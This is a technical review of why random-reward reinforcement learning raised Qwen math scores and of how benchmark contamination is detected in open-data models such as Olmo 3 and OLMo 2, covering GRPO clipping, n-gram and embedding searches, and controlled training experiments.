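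Neither memory nor formatting explains how a random reward could push a model in a useful direction. In plain GRPO without clipping, it shouldn't. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, because each is measured from the group's average. When a coin decides the rewards, every answer also has the same expected advantage. If $G$ equal numbers add up to zero, each of them must be zero:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat{A}_i = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[\hat{A}_1] = \dots = \mathbb{E}[\hat{A}_G] \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[\hat{A}_i] = 0$$

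GRPO multiplies each answer's advantage by the direction that would make that answer more likely. Since the coin flip doesn't depend on the answer, the average update is also zero. Individual updates are not zero, so they change the model at random but in no consistent direction.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) derive the same prediction differently in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in RLVR grading. They multiply the learning signal by $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$, where $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers that earn a reward and $\rho^-$ is the share of right answers that don't. If a fair coin decides the rewards, both shares are one half, so $J$ is zero and theory predicts drift instead of learning.

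Clipping changes the calculation. Let $R$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. With the 20 percent limit, upward and downward pushes cancel on average while $R$ is between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2 only the downward pushes remain, and below 0.8 only the upward ones do. If $\mu$ is the average size of the push in one direction, the expected update is

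$$\begin{cases} +\mu\,\nabla R & \text{if } R < 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{if } 0.8 \le R \le 1.2 \\ -\mu\,\nabla R & \text{if } R > 1.2 \end{cases}$$

where $\nabla R$ is the direction that raises the token's probability. Clipping therefore pulls a token back when it has drifted too far either way.

The pull is uneven because no probability can exceed 1. Shao and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, so clipping never pulls it down. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024. Clipping therefore soon reverses part of any chance increase in an unlikely token's probability, but not in a likely token's. Over many updates, this should make the model do more of what it already does often, which in Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes writing useful code.

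The argument applies only if the model is updated several times on each batch of answers, because $R$ is exactly 1 at the first update and clipping has no effect there. In the main experiments, the model wrote 1,024 answers at a time and learned from them in eight updates of 128 answers each. Shao and colleagues could remove clipping by deleting it from the code, using the whole batch in one update, or making each batch small enough for one update.

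With clipping, the average probability of the tokens in Qwen's answers rose along with its code use and score. Without clipping, token probabilities stayed roughly flat and the runs showed no robust improvement over 650 steps. But when the researchers repeated the unclipped runs with other random seeds, the results varied a lot and some runs improved by chance. The paper's first version presents the clipping explanation as a conjecture and leaves the exact mechanism to future work, while the abstract of the February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation.

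### Is the clipping effect big enough?

*Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that clipping can't be the cause. The researchers repeated the experiment with the same model, training questions and main settings, and found that clipping never affected more than 0.2 percent of tokens. Using an average of 0.1 percent, they calculated that the ordinary, unclipped part of the update is at least about 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes. They conclude that the correction is too small to teach the model anything.

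However, the bound compares only the sizes of the two parts, and they add up differently over many updates. Under random rewards, the unclipped part is noise that averages out to zero, while the clipping correction may keep pushing the same way. If the ratio is exactly 17, the noise is independent from one update to the next, and the correction always has the same direction, then after $n$ updates the noise has typically added up to $17\sqrt{n}$ and the correction to $n$. The two are equal after $17^2 = 289$ updates, fewer than in the original experiments, which ran for 300 steps with several updates in each. This doesn't show that the clipping explanation is right, because the real ratio could be far higher than 17 and the correction less consistent, but it does mean that the bound alone can't rule that explanation out.

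The training runs are stronger evidence. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it, nearly the reverse of the pattern Shao and colleagues report. Both teams saw unclipped runs improve, so clipping isn't necessary for a gain. They disagree about what usually happens, and the results vary too much for a handful of runs on each side to settle it.

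They do agree that clipping makes the model's answers more predictable. The later study measured this with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible answers. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, and scores could improve in both cases. Concentrating the model on its most likely answers therefore can't be the only way random rewards raise a score.

### A starting score that was too low

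Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. Most of them reported a score for the untrained model well below the one published by Qwen's developers or independent evaluations. In quite a few, the trained model was worse than the untrained model when measured properly. Chandak and colleagues suggest that better prompts, recommended sampling settings, longer answer limits and more careful extraction of the final answer could have produced the same improvement without any training.

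*Reasoning or Memorization?* identifies the chat template as one likely cause. A chat template is the fixed wording and markers that wrap a user's request so that a chat model recognises it. Base models have had little or no training on such templates. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6 percent on MATH-500 with the official template and 72.2 percent without it. Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.0 percent with the template and 67.6 percent without it.

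These scores change what the original result means. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4 percent, close to its score with the template, and training with random rewards raised it to 70.8 percent. The untrained model scores slightly higher than that without the template. Training on correct answers reached 78.5 percent, only about 6 points above that untrained score.

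The template also accounts for part of the difference between models, since the models that had the most points to recover from it gained the most. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 38.8 percent with its template and 43.6 without, so it had only about 5 points to recover. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct lost less than 2 points to the template, and the reward experiments in *Reasoning or Memorization?* improved it only marginally.

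This account fits the size of the gain better than it identifies the cause. It doesn't explain why coin flips, rather than some other disturbance, should move a model away from a bad response to its template. It is also compatible with contamination, because some of the 72.2 percent may come from memory.

Oertell and colleagues (2025) are the most sceptical. According to the summary in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, they attribute the reported gains to quirks of the training algorithm and the evaluation. In their experiments, random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. These results agree with the theory for unclipped updates and with the large variation between seeds, but they don't explain why several teams have seen large gains from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

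### Do stronger models gain more?

*Exploration vs Exploitation* also reports gains outside the main Qwen series, in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on answers from its reasoning model R1. Random rewards without clipping raised the model's MATH-500 score from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, but around step 150 the updates became too large and performance collapsed. The model also improved with clipping, and its performance did not collapse.

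The researchers then trained models on harder problems from past AIME competitions. R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B improved early in training, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated and made little progress. On the easier training set, the small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't match the larger models' gains. These results suggest that a model benefits from training when it is strong relative to the questions, regardless of its family.

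QwQ-32B adds little to the comparison between families because it comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. The distilled Llama is more useful, and it disproves the claim that random rewards work only on Qwen. But it can't rule out a role for contamination, because the researchers say that both its base model and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500. The researchers can show that contamination alone isn't enough for a large gain, since Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is probably contaminated too and gained much less.

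To explain the role of strength, they propose a reward-misalignment model. Suppose the model writes $G$ answers and $n_c$ of them are right. Correct grading would give the right answers a combined advantage (before dividing by the standard deviation) of $n_c(G-n_c)/G$. Random grading gives them zero on average. The difference, which they call damage, is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}$$

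With 16 answers, the damage is 4 if eight are right and 1.75 if fourteen are right. A strong model therefore loses less, and its training varies less from step to step, which fits the smoother curves the researchers saw at higher accuracy.

The formula doesn't explain why the score rises, because losing less of the training signal doesn't push a model in the right direction. The formula is also symmetrical, so a very weak model with two right answers out of sixteen also has a damage of 1.75. The researchers break the damage down further and argue that less of a strong model's damage comes from rewarding wrong answers. But the total damage always equals the whole signal that correct grading would have provided, so it is small for a strong model because the model had little left to learn from those questions.

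Mao and colleagues tested whether the quality of the sampled answers can explain which models benefit. They took two OLMo 2 checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly after midtraining began, and trained both on the same stored answers, using the same coin flips to assign rewards, so the number of correct answers rewarded was the same for both. They ran each combination 16 times.

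| Model that wrote the answers | Average gain, end of pretraining | Average gain, early midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | +0.6 | +4.5 |
| Early midtraining | +2.9 | +13.7 |

The midtraining checkpoint gained more from either set, so the gains must depend partly on the model being trained as well as on the answers and rewards. Greater overall strength could still explain the difference, since the midtraining checkpoint started at 13.5 percent and the other at 2.5 percent.

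In another experiment, they replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. The best of 32 runs with random rewards raised the score from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. When they removed the instruction as well, no score rose above 23 percent. Because the training text contained no problem to solve and no answer to remember, the successful runs must have changed how the model responds to mathematics instructions in general, as the formatting and habit explanations would predict. Mao and colleagues report the same pattern for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

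Their summary of work by Clay and colleagues (2026) supports the same conclusion for Qwen2.5-Math. Random rewards improved the model when the training prompts were mathematics questions. With prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations, it improved little on MATH and declined on the AMC questions.

### Why more families would not have settled the cause

The comparison between families showed that the effect of random rewards depends on the model, but it could not show which property was responsible because the two models differed in several ways at once. Compared with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen more of the test questions, had a larger drop in score when the chat template was used, had a useful habit of writing code and was better at mathematics. Each of these differences could explain why Qwen would gain more. Adding another Llama model with the same properties as the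 first would make the contrast more reliable but would not help identify the cause.

Qwen and Llama also respond differently when some rewards are reversed rather than decided by coin flips. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Lv and colleagues, who rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones on some training questions. With 40 percent of questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent under correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 percent reversed. According to the formula for $J$, Llama should only have learned more slowly, but the formula has no term for the model.

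The stored-answer experiment came closer to isolating a cause because its two models had the same architecture and number of parameters, and almost the same training history. Mao and colleagues could run it only because the Allen Institute for AI had published OLMo 2's intermediate checkpoints. The Qwen experiments all began from finished models, without such checkpoints.

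## How can released training data show whether a model saw a benchmark?

Alibaba has not released Qwen's training text, so researchers had to infer from the model's behaviour, such as its ability to complete partially shown MATH-500 questions, that it had seen many of them. With an open-data model, they can search the training text directly. This is difficult because the text contains trillions of tokens and a test question may appear in different words.

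### What an open-data release contains

Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with the data from every stage of its training.

| Stage | Dataset | Amount used |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Dolma 3 Mix | up to 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix | 100 billion tokens |
| Training on long documents | Dolma 3 Longmino Mix | 50 billion tokens (7B model) or 100 billion (32B model) |
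| Post-training | Dolci | separate sets for each version of the model and each training method |

The release also includes intermediate checkpoints, training logs, and the code for preparing the data, training the models and scoring them.

The developers published their mixes (the tokens they trained on) as well as the larger pools they drew them from, which helps with an audit. A test question found in the 9-trillion-token pretraining pool may have been left out of the mix. A document in the pool can also appear several times in the mix.

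The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published Olmicro, the newest Olmo release, on 30 November 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with their training data, code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Ai2 has also published logs, evaluation results and some shorter experiments on model architecture. Olmicro is a modern version of Pythia, a 2023 suite whose training text, The Pile, is also public. Pythia is still useful for checking detection methods, but it can't replace Qwen in most experiments because its largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

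Ettinger and colleagues list three other families as fully open: Marin from Stanford, Apertus, and K2-V2 from the LLM360 project. Marin and Apertus, like Olmo, include data from successive stages of training. The more recent K2-Horizon also comes with its data and checkpoints.

### Following one question through a search

MBPP is a benchmark of short Python exercises. Question 297 is "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure", which means turning a list like [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. To check whether a model saw this question, an auditor would usually first normalise the text by making it lower case and removing punctuation and extra spaces, so that trivial differences don't hide a match.

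The simplest method is to search the training data for the exact text of a benchmark question. Reading through trillions of tokens for every question would take too long, so researchers build an index first. *InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) uses an engine called infini-gram. Its index is a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text, sorted by the text that starts there. The positions of all copies of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the range it searches, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. About 42 halvings are enough to reach a single entry in a list for the OLMo 2 corpus, which has 4.6 trillion tokens.

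Infini-gram searches quickly but finds only exact matches. In the index that Ruckdeschel and colleagues used, a word with an opening quotation mark does not match the same word without one, and one extra word in the middle of a phrase prevents a match.

Auditors therefore also look for shared n-grams, which are sequences of n words or tokens. The results depend heavily on n. OpenAI looked for 13-word overlaps when it checked GPT-3's training data, but question 297 has only ten words, so a 13-word search could match it only if the solution were included. With n = 3, the question has eight sequences, from "write a function" to "nested list structure". A web page containing the sentence "Write a function to flatten a nested list" would share four of them, an overlap of 50 percent.

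Half of that overlap comes from "write a function" and "a function to", which appear in countless programming exercises. Ai2's tool decon, which Ettinger and colleagues built to clean Olmo 3's midtraining data, allows for this by giving rare n-grams more weight:

$$O = \frac{\sum_{x \in U_t \cap U_e} \text{idf}(x)}{\sum_{y \in U_e} \text{idf}(y)}$$

Here $U_e$ is the set of n-grams in the test question, $U_t$ is the set in the matching part of the training document, and idf (inverse document frequency) is a weight that is larger for rarer n-grams. If the two common n-grams each had a weight of 1 and the other six each had a weight of 5, the web page would score 12 out of 32, or 37.5 percent.

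To save time, decon checks a training document only at regular intervals. When it finds an n-gram from a test question, it searches outwards in both directions and collects matches until it reaches 11 misses. It then combines the scores for the question and the answer, normally with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. A short question is weaker evidence, so one with only eight distinct n-grams keeps 70 percent of its usual weight and the answer gets the rest.

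Someone still has to read a sample of the matches. Ettinger and colleagues did this to tune decon's threshold, and they also had to fix errors in the tool. The first version left questions from the reading test SQuAD v2 in the training data because of a mistake in preparing the text.

### A match with no words in common

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found a different kind of match for MBPP question 297 in Olmo 3's midtraining data. The match is a Python function described as taking a list "that may contain other lists" and returning a flattened list of all its elements. The description shares no three-word sequence with the question, so its overlap is zero. The code differs too, since MBPP's solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists, while the function in the training data calls itself on each inner list.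 A model that has learned this function can still answer the question.

To find such matches, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compare two lists, $u$ and $v$, by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

A value near 1 means that the lists point in nearly the same direction. This often reflects a shared topic rather than a shared problem, so a person or another language model has to check whether the closest matches are the same problem.

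Embedding also takes a lot of computing time. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end processors to embed 260 gigabytes of text. OLMo 2's training data is more than 22 terabytes, so embedding it on the same equipment would take nearly six months.

InfiniSearch, a system by Ruckdeschel and colleagues, searches a corpus by meaning without embedding all of it. A language model suggests terms related to a query, such as "compassion fatigue" for "vicarious trauma", and infini-gram finds documents that contain suitable combinations of them. Smaller models then rank only those documents by meaning.

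A case study of one answer compared InfiniSearch with OLMoTrace, an Ai2 tool that links a model's answers to training documents containing the same words. When OLMo 2 listed the symptoms of vicarious trauma as "anxiety, depression, burnout", OLMoTrace returned documents with the same list in passages about perfectionism and doctors' mental health, while InfiniSearch found documents about vicarious trauma. Nobody has yet measured how many paraphrased test questions InfiniSearch would find.

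### How much contamination audits have found

Ettinger and colleagues found that contamination in Olmo 3's midtraining sources was often blatant. Older public collections such as Flan contained complete test or validation sets, with the questions pasted into templates. The decontamination tool Decon removed more than 60,000 training examples that came from the reading test DROP alone.

They also repeated a midtraining run of 100 billion tokens with the contaminated data left in, to see whether it changed the scores. The model scored higher on DROP, SQuAD and a mathematics test with the contamination. But it scored lower on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, even though that test had leaked completely. Marin's developers had seen the same thing and attributed it to formatting, since the leaked questions were laid out differently from those in the test. A match in the training data is therefore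 not enough to show that a score is too high.

Decon looks for matching text, so it can miss paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues searched for these by embedding a random 1 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining data and all of its post-training data. For each test question, they took up to 100 of the closest matches from each of five datasets and asked a language model whether they were duplicates. Under their broad definition, a training example is a duplicate if it sets the same task as the test question, sets a more general task that includes it, or supplies the insight needed to solve it.

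Every MBPP question had at least one duplicate by this definition, as did 75.9 percent of the questions from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. The researchers then ran standard decontamination methods on these duplicates, and no single method removed more than 6.5 percent of them. Olmo 3's procedure removed 5.83 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.10 percent of the MBPP ones.

The percentages for whole tests are sensitive to the judge's mistakes, because one wrong verdict among hundreds is enough to count a question as contaminated. In a sample the researchers labelled by hand, the judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5 percent of the pairs that weren't duplicates. A stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs, but even if this cut the error rate to 1 percent, a question with 100 matches that weren't duplicates would have a 63 percent chance of at least one being wrongly flagged,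 assuming the errors are independent.

Such errors hardly affect the MBPP result, because about 40 percent of its sampled matches were duplicates, far more than the errors could produce. The CodeForces figure is less certain. It could also be too low, because the judge missed about 30 percent of the training examples that covered only part of a CodeForces problem, and the search left out most of the pretraining data.

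"Contamination" may not be the right word for the MBPP matches. Flattening a list is a common exercise, and a model trained on a lot of Python would probably see it even if nobody had copied the test. The result does show that MBPP can't measure how well Olmo 3 handles unfamiliar tasks. Whether that makes the score misleading depends on what it is supposed to measure.

Some evidence suggests that training on paraphrased test questions can raise scores more than ordinary practice would. When researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, accuracy rose from 66 to about 86 percent on both halves. Fine-tuning on similar texts that weren't duplicates made little difference. On the logic-puzzle test ZebraLogic, however, training on reworded questions barely helped and sometimes lowered the score.

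Spiesberger and colleagues also found that the reinforcement-learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct contained at least 49.5 percent of the ZebraLogic test set, word for word. Ettinger and colleagues report scores on that test. They have since fixed the mistake.

### Which matches should developers remove?

Because string searches miss so much, developers might instead remove every training problem similar in meaning to a test problem. In *What Should We Remove?*, Xin (2026) measured what they would lose by doing so. Xin compared about 1.67 million training problems from sixteen public RLVR datasets with six mathematics tests, including MATH-500 and three years of AIME. One of the datasets is DeepScaleR, the source of the training questions in the coin-flip experiments.

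Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs of training and test problems without knowing which rules had flagged them. The percentages below come from 146 of these pairs, from datasets and test questions Xin had set aside for a final check. The last column covers all sixteen datasets.

| Removal rule | Flagged pairs that were contaminated | Contaminated pairs found | Problems removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 7% | 82 |
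| Exact match or high word overlap | 70% | 30% | 1,021 |
| The same, or similarity of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% | 2,720 |
| The same, or similarity of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% | 16,067 |
| Exact match, plus a language model's verdict on most other candidates | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

A developer who removes only exact matches will therefore leave nearly all the known contamination in place. Lowering the similarity threshold finds almost all of it but also removes many legitimate problems. In a separate sample of 80 training problems, the 0.80 rule removed 59, and the reviewers judged 52 of those removals mistaken.

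The rule that uses a language model as judge did much better, but it isn't quite as reliable as the table suggests. On the other 448 pairs, its precision was 95 percent, or 81 percent if every pair the reviewers were unsure about counts as an error. All the rules choose from candidates that the same three searches found, so the second column of percentages leaves out any contamination that all three missed.

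Xin also defines contamination more narrowly than Spiesberger and colleagues do. Xin treats a test problem with new numbers as a distinct problem, so removing it from the training data counts as an error. Under the broader definition, removing it would often be correct, because training on it could teach the model everything it needs for the test. Some of the 52 mistakes may be removals of this kind. A developer has to decide what the test is for before choosing a threshold.

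### Detecting contamination without the data

None of these searches is possible for Qwen or Llama. Researchers have instead developed statistical tests to detect traces of training in a model's predictions, much as the partial-question test is used to detect them in its answers. Researchers can check these tests on open-data models, because they usually know whether those models were trained on the text in question.

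Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, checked three of these methods on 25 models. LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect texts with similar texts that the model has definitely not seen. If the model predicts the suspect texts systematically better, the test classifies them as training data. When no unseen texts are available, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference trains another language model to write some.

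CoDeC places another example from the same dataset before each text and measures whether the model's predictions improve. An extra example usually improves predictions on unfamiliar data but does little for data the model was trained on. If the added example makes predictions worse for more than 80 percent of the texts, CoDeC counts the dataset as contaminated.

| Method | Correct verdicts on Pythia | Correct verdicts on OLMo 2 |
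|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 |
| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 |

Over all their experiments, which also covered medical and Polish models, 201 of 335 verdicts were correct, or 60 percent.

Some of the better numbers in the table are misleading. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference got 13 of 15 verdicts right on OLMo 2 by returning "not trained on this" 14 times, and that was the expected verdict in 12 of the 15 cases. CoDeC got half the Pythia verdicts right because it flagged every text as training data, including the held-out texts. On average, its scores separate pretraining data from unrelated tests, but they don't separate the training half of a dataset from the test half.

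LLM Dataset Inference did well on Pythia because The Pile has a held-out portion that closely resembles the rest. Benchmarks rarely have a held-out set that similar. On OLMo 2, the method correctly flagged the training questions from GSM8K as seen, but it also flagged those from MMLU and DROP, which Zarzecki and colleagues count as unseen. They suggest that the training and test questions in these benchmarks differ in style or difficulty, and that this difference led to the incorrect results.

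Ettinger and colleagues found tens of thousands of DROP training questions in the sources for Olmo 3, hidden in collections such as Flan. If OLMo 2's data also contained them, some of the supposed false alarms were correct. A search of the released data could settle this. The overall results would probably not change much, because Post-Hoc Dataset Inference gave a negative result for the same questions and would lose as many points as the other method gained.

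Zarzecki and colleagues also ran two of the methods on Qwen 3, Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3. Most families showed signs of contamination, but Gemma 3 showed fewer, and the researchers infer that it was probably not trained on GSM8K's training questions. This is only weak evidence that Gemma 3 is less contaminated, because the same methods were often wrong about models whose training data is known.

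### What a search can miss

Searching only a sample of the training data can easily miss a rare document. If a test question appears once in the pretraining data, a 1 percent sample has a 1 percent chance of including it. The question would need about 70 scattered copies to have an even chance of appearing in the sample. Spiesberger and colleagues found no MuSR questions in Olmo 3's data. That is good evidence that the questions were absent from the post-training data, which they searched completely, but not that they were absent from the pretraining data, which they only sampled.

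In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) wanted to test whether language models can fill gaps in historical records, so they needed documents that the models had never seen. They searched all of OLMo 2's training data for every sentence in 20,686 documents from a collection of Black writing and thought. They treated documents with at least 100 matches as seen and removed them, which excluded 21 percent of the collection.

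As a check, OLMo 2 was given the opening 20 sentences of 500 documents labelled as seen and 500 labelled as unseen. Its continuations were slightly closer to the real text for the seen documents (average similarity 0.301, against 0.278 for the unseen ones), so the labels are somewhat informative. However, the threshold of 100 matches makes long documents more likely to be labelled as seen. Documents with that label average about 6,700 tokens, and the others about 1,900. A 50-sentence letter that appears once in the training data would be labelled as unseen, because it can have only 50 matches unless some of its sentences also occur elsewhere. The share of sentences with a match would have been a better measure than the number of matches.

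All these audits also assume that the developers released the data they used. Gaperon's developers, who released another open-data family, point out that outsiders can hardly verify this. A complete check would require repeating the training, which few outsiders could afford. Resuming training from one published checkpoint and comparing the result with the next would test only a small part of the run. The check by Sui and colleagues suggests that OLMo 2 did learn from the released text, but it couldn't reveal a file the developers had left out.

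An audit of Olmo provides no direct evidence about Qwen. Both developers may have used some of the same public collections, so finding benchmark items in one of them makes it more plausible that Qwen saw those items too, but only Alibaba can check Qwen's training data. Spiesberger and colleagues also warn against concluding that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, since they could find the duplicates only because its developers had published the data.

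An open-data model lets researchers avoid the problem in new experiments. Ettinger and colleagues trained one version of Olmo 3 with reinforcement learning straight from the base model. They checked the RLVR questions against the pretraining and midtraining data and removed the matches. If a training method raises scores in that setting, copied questions are unlikely to be the reason, though paraphrased ones could be.

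## Can experiments on the training data explain why families differ?

A search of the training data can show that it contains a test question, but not how the model would have scored without that question. Measuring this requires training a second model the same way but with the question removed. Other explanations for the differences between families need the same kind of test, so some researchers have started to change one part of a model's training and measure the effect.

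Usually they want to know how the ingredient changes what a model gains from reinforcement learning. If $\Delta(t, m)$ is again the change in score when a researcher applies method $t$ to base model $m$, the effect of ingredient $x$ is

$$\Delta(t, m_{+x}) - \Delta(t, m_{-x})$$

where $m_{+x}$ and $m_{-x}$ are two base models that differ only in $x$. Suppose reinforcement learning takes the model with the ingredient from 20 to 50 percent and its twin from 15 to 20. The gains are 30 and 5 points, so the ingredient adds 25 points to the gain. Comparing the final scores alone would give 30, because the ingredient had already added 5 points before reinforcement learning began.

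### Olmo 3 RL-Zero

Ettinger and colleagues built Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, as a test bed for such experiments. For the mathematics version, they collected questions from four public datasets, kept one question from each group of similar questions in the three largest datasets, and removed questions that matched the pretraining, midtraining or evaluation data. They also dropped questions that the base model solved in all eight attempts, which left 13,314 questions.

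The 7-billion-parameter model trained for 2,000 steps, answering 32 questions eight times each at every step. Its average score on the 2024 and 2025 AIME rose steeply for the first couple of hundred steps, then more slowly, and levelled off at about 50 percent. Its starting and final scores were close to those of DAPO, a well-known RLVR experiment that used the larger Qwen2.5-32B and about ten times as many steps. Correct rewards can therefore produce large gains outside the Qwen family.

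The share of questions that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts also rose, and Ettinger and colleagues take this as a sign that training pushed it beyond its initial abilities. That conclusion is less secure, because the share can also rise when the model improves on questions it could already solve occasionally. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a question on each attempt will solve it at least once in 32 attempts about 28 percent of the time. If training raises the chance per attempt to 5 percent, that figure becomes 81 percent.

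The screening is also less complete for the tests than for the training questions. Ettinger and colleagues removed test questions mainly from the base model's midtraining and long-document data, because earlier research suggests that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. The midtraining data includes web pages collected up to June 2025, some months after that year's AIME, so the test's date doesn't rule out contamination and the result depends on how well the cleaning worked.

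### What a flat result can prove

As a negative control, Ettinger and colleagues repeated the training with coin-flip rewards. On every benchmark they checked, the score either fell or stayed flat apart from random fluctuations. They conclude that their cleaning succeeded, since coin-flip rewards should otherwise have brought out memorised answers, as such rewards may have done in Qwen.

The control is good evidence that RL-Zero's gains depend on correct rewards. It is weaker evidence that the data is clean, because a contaminated model might also have stayed flat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that contamination seemed as likely as not beforehand, and that coin flips leave the score flat in 90 percent of clean models and 40 percent of contaminated ones. After a flat result, the probability of contamination is

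$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 0.31$$

If 80 percent of contaminated models stayed flat, the probability would only fall from 50 to 47 percent.

Flat results could be common even in contaminated models. If Shao and colleagues are right, random rewards help only a model that already has a useful habit to strengthen, and Olmo 3 may have none. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could also regain about 20 points that it had lost because of its chat template. Ettinger and colleagues avoided most of this kind of loss by choosing the prompt that worked best for the untrained model, which left less to regain.

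Olmo 3's training algorithm also has a higher upper clipping limit, 27.2 percent instead of 20, so a token with a probability of 0.02 can reach 0.0254 instead of 0.024. This lets unlikely tokens gain more probability and should weaken training's tendency to reinforce the model's existing behaviour.

RL-Zero's settings also specify one update per batch of answers, which is one of the ways Shao and colleagues switched clipping off. Clipping may still have had some effect on Olmo 3, because the answers it trains on can come from a version of the model up to eight steps old. But if clipping caused the gains in Qwen, this set-up was less likely to reproduce them.

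Ettinger and colleagues also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which probably matters less here. The standard deviation of eight fair coin flips is usually close to 0.5, so leaving out the division roughly halves every advantage, and common training software largely compensates for a uniform change in scale.

A positive control is possible because Ettinger and colleagues had already trained a matching base model on midtraining data that still contained the test questions. Coin-flip training on that model would show whether the method can detect contamination in Olmo 3. If that model improved and the clean one didn't, the flat result would be much stronger evidence.

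### Training on the test deliberately

Deliberately training a model on test questions shows how much contamination can raise its score. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes French-English models with open training data and 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. For one variant, Garlic, the researchers took a partly trained model and continued training it on a mix of ordinary data and the test sets of the benchmarks used to evaluate it.

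The contamination raised Garlic's scores to competitive levels, but even when test data made up 75 percent of the training mix, Garlic beat comparable open models only moderately. Its ordinary writing also got somewhat worse. A model can evidently be trained on a great deal of test data without getting a near-perfect score, so a middling score is weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on test data.

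Garlic also did well on benchmarks that Godey and colleagues had left out of the final stage. It may have learned the phrasing typical of such tests, or improved at the underlying skills. Either way, contamination with one test can apparently raise scores on another. Researchers who estimate the effect of contamination by comparing scores on old and new tests could therefore underestimate it, because the new scores may be inflated too.

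Contamination can also enter the data without anyone adding it deliberately. Many developers use a small model to select high-quality web pages for pretraining. Godey and colleagues found that these filters tend to score leaked test questions very highly, so keeping only the top-scoring pages can increase the share of test questions in the data.

### Giving Llama the habits of Qwen

Even without contamination, Qwen might learn more from reinforcement learning because it starts with better reasoning habits. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game needs little mathematical knowledge but a lot of trying and checking.

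Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B were each trained for 250 steps with PPO, an older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60 percent and Llama about 30. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate.

Gandhi and colleagues then used another language model to count four behaviours in the answers:

- verification, or checking a result
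- backtracking, or giving up an approach that isn't working
- setting subgoals
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the habits causing the gains, but the gains could also have come from another advantage that Qwen had along with these habits.

To separate the two, the researchers briefly fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to include the behaviours, and then repeated the same reinforcement learning. When the solutions included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. Reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviours that helped in Countdown. As it went on, Llama fine-tuned on all four behaviours did more backtracking and verification, and less subgoal setting and backward chaining.

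In the comparison conditions, Llama stayed at about 30 to 35 percent when the examples contained no reasoning, or meaningless filler of the same length, so longer answers alone weren't enough. Examples that showed the behaviours but ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, which means Llama can't have improved just because Claude had shown it the right solutions.

The researchers also ran something close to the reverse experiment. When they fine-tuned Qwen on examples without reasoning, it stopped using the behaviours and its training went less well. This supports the idea that Qwen needed the behaviours, although these examples could also have damaged other abilities.

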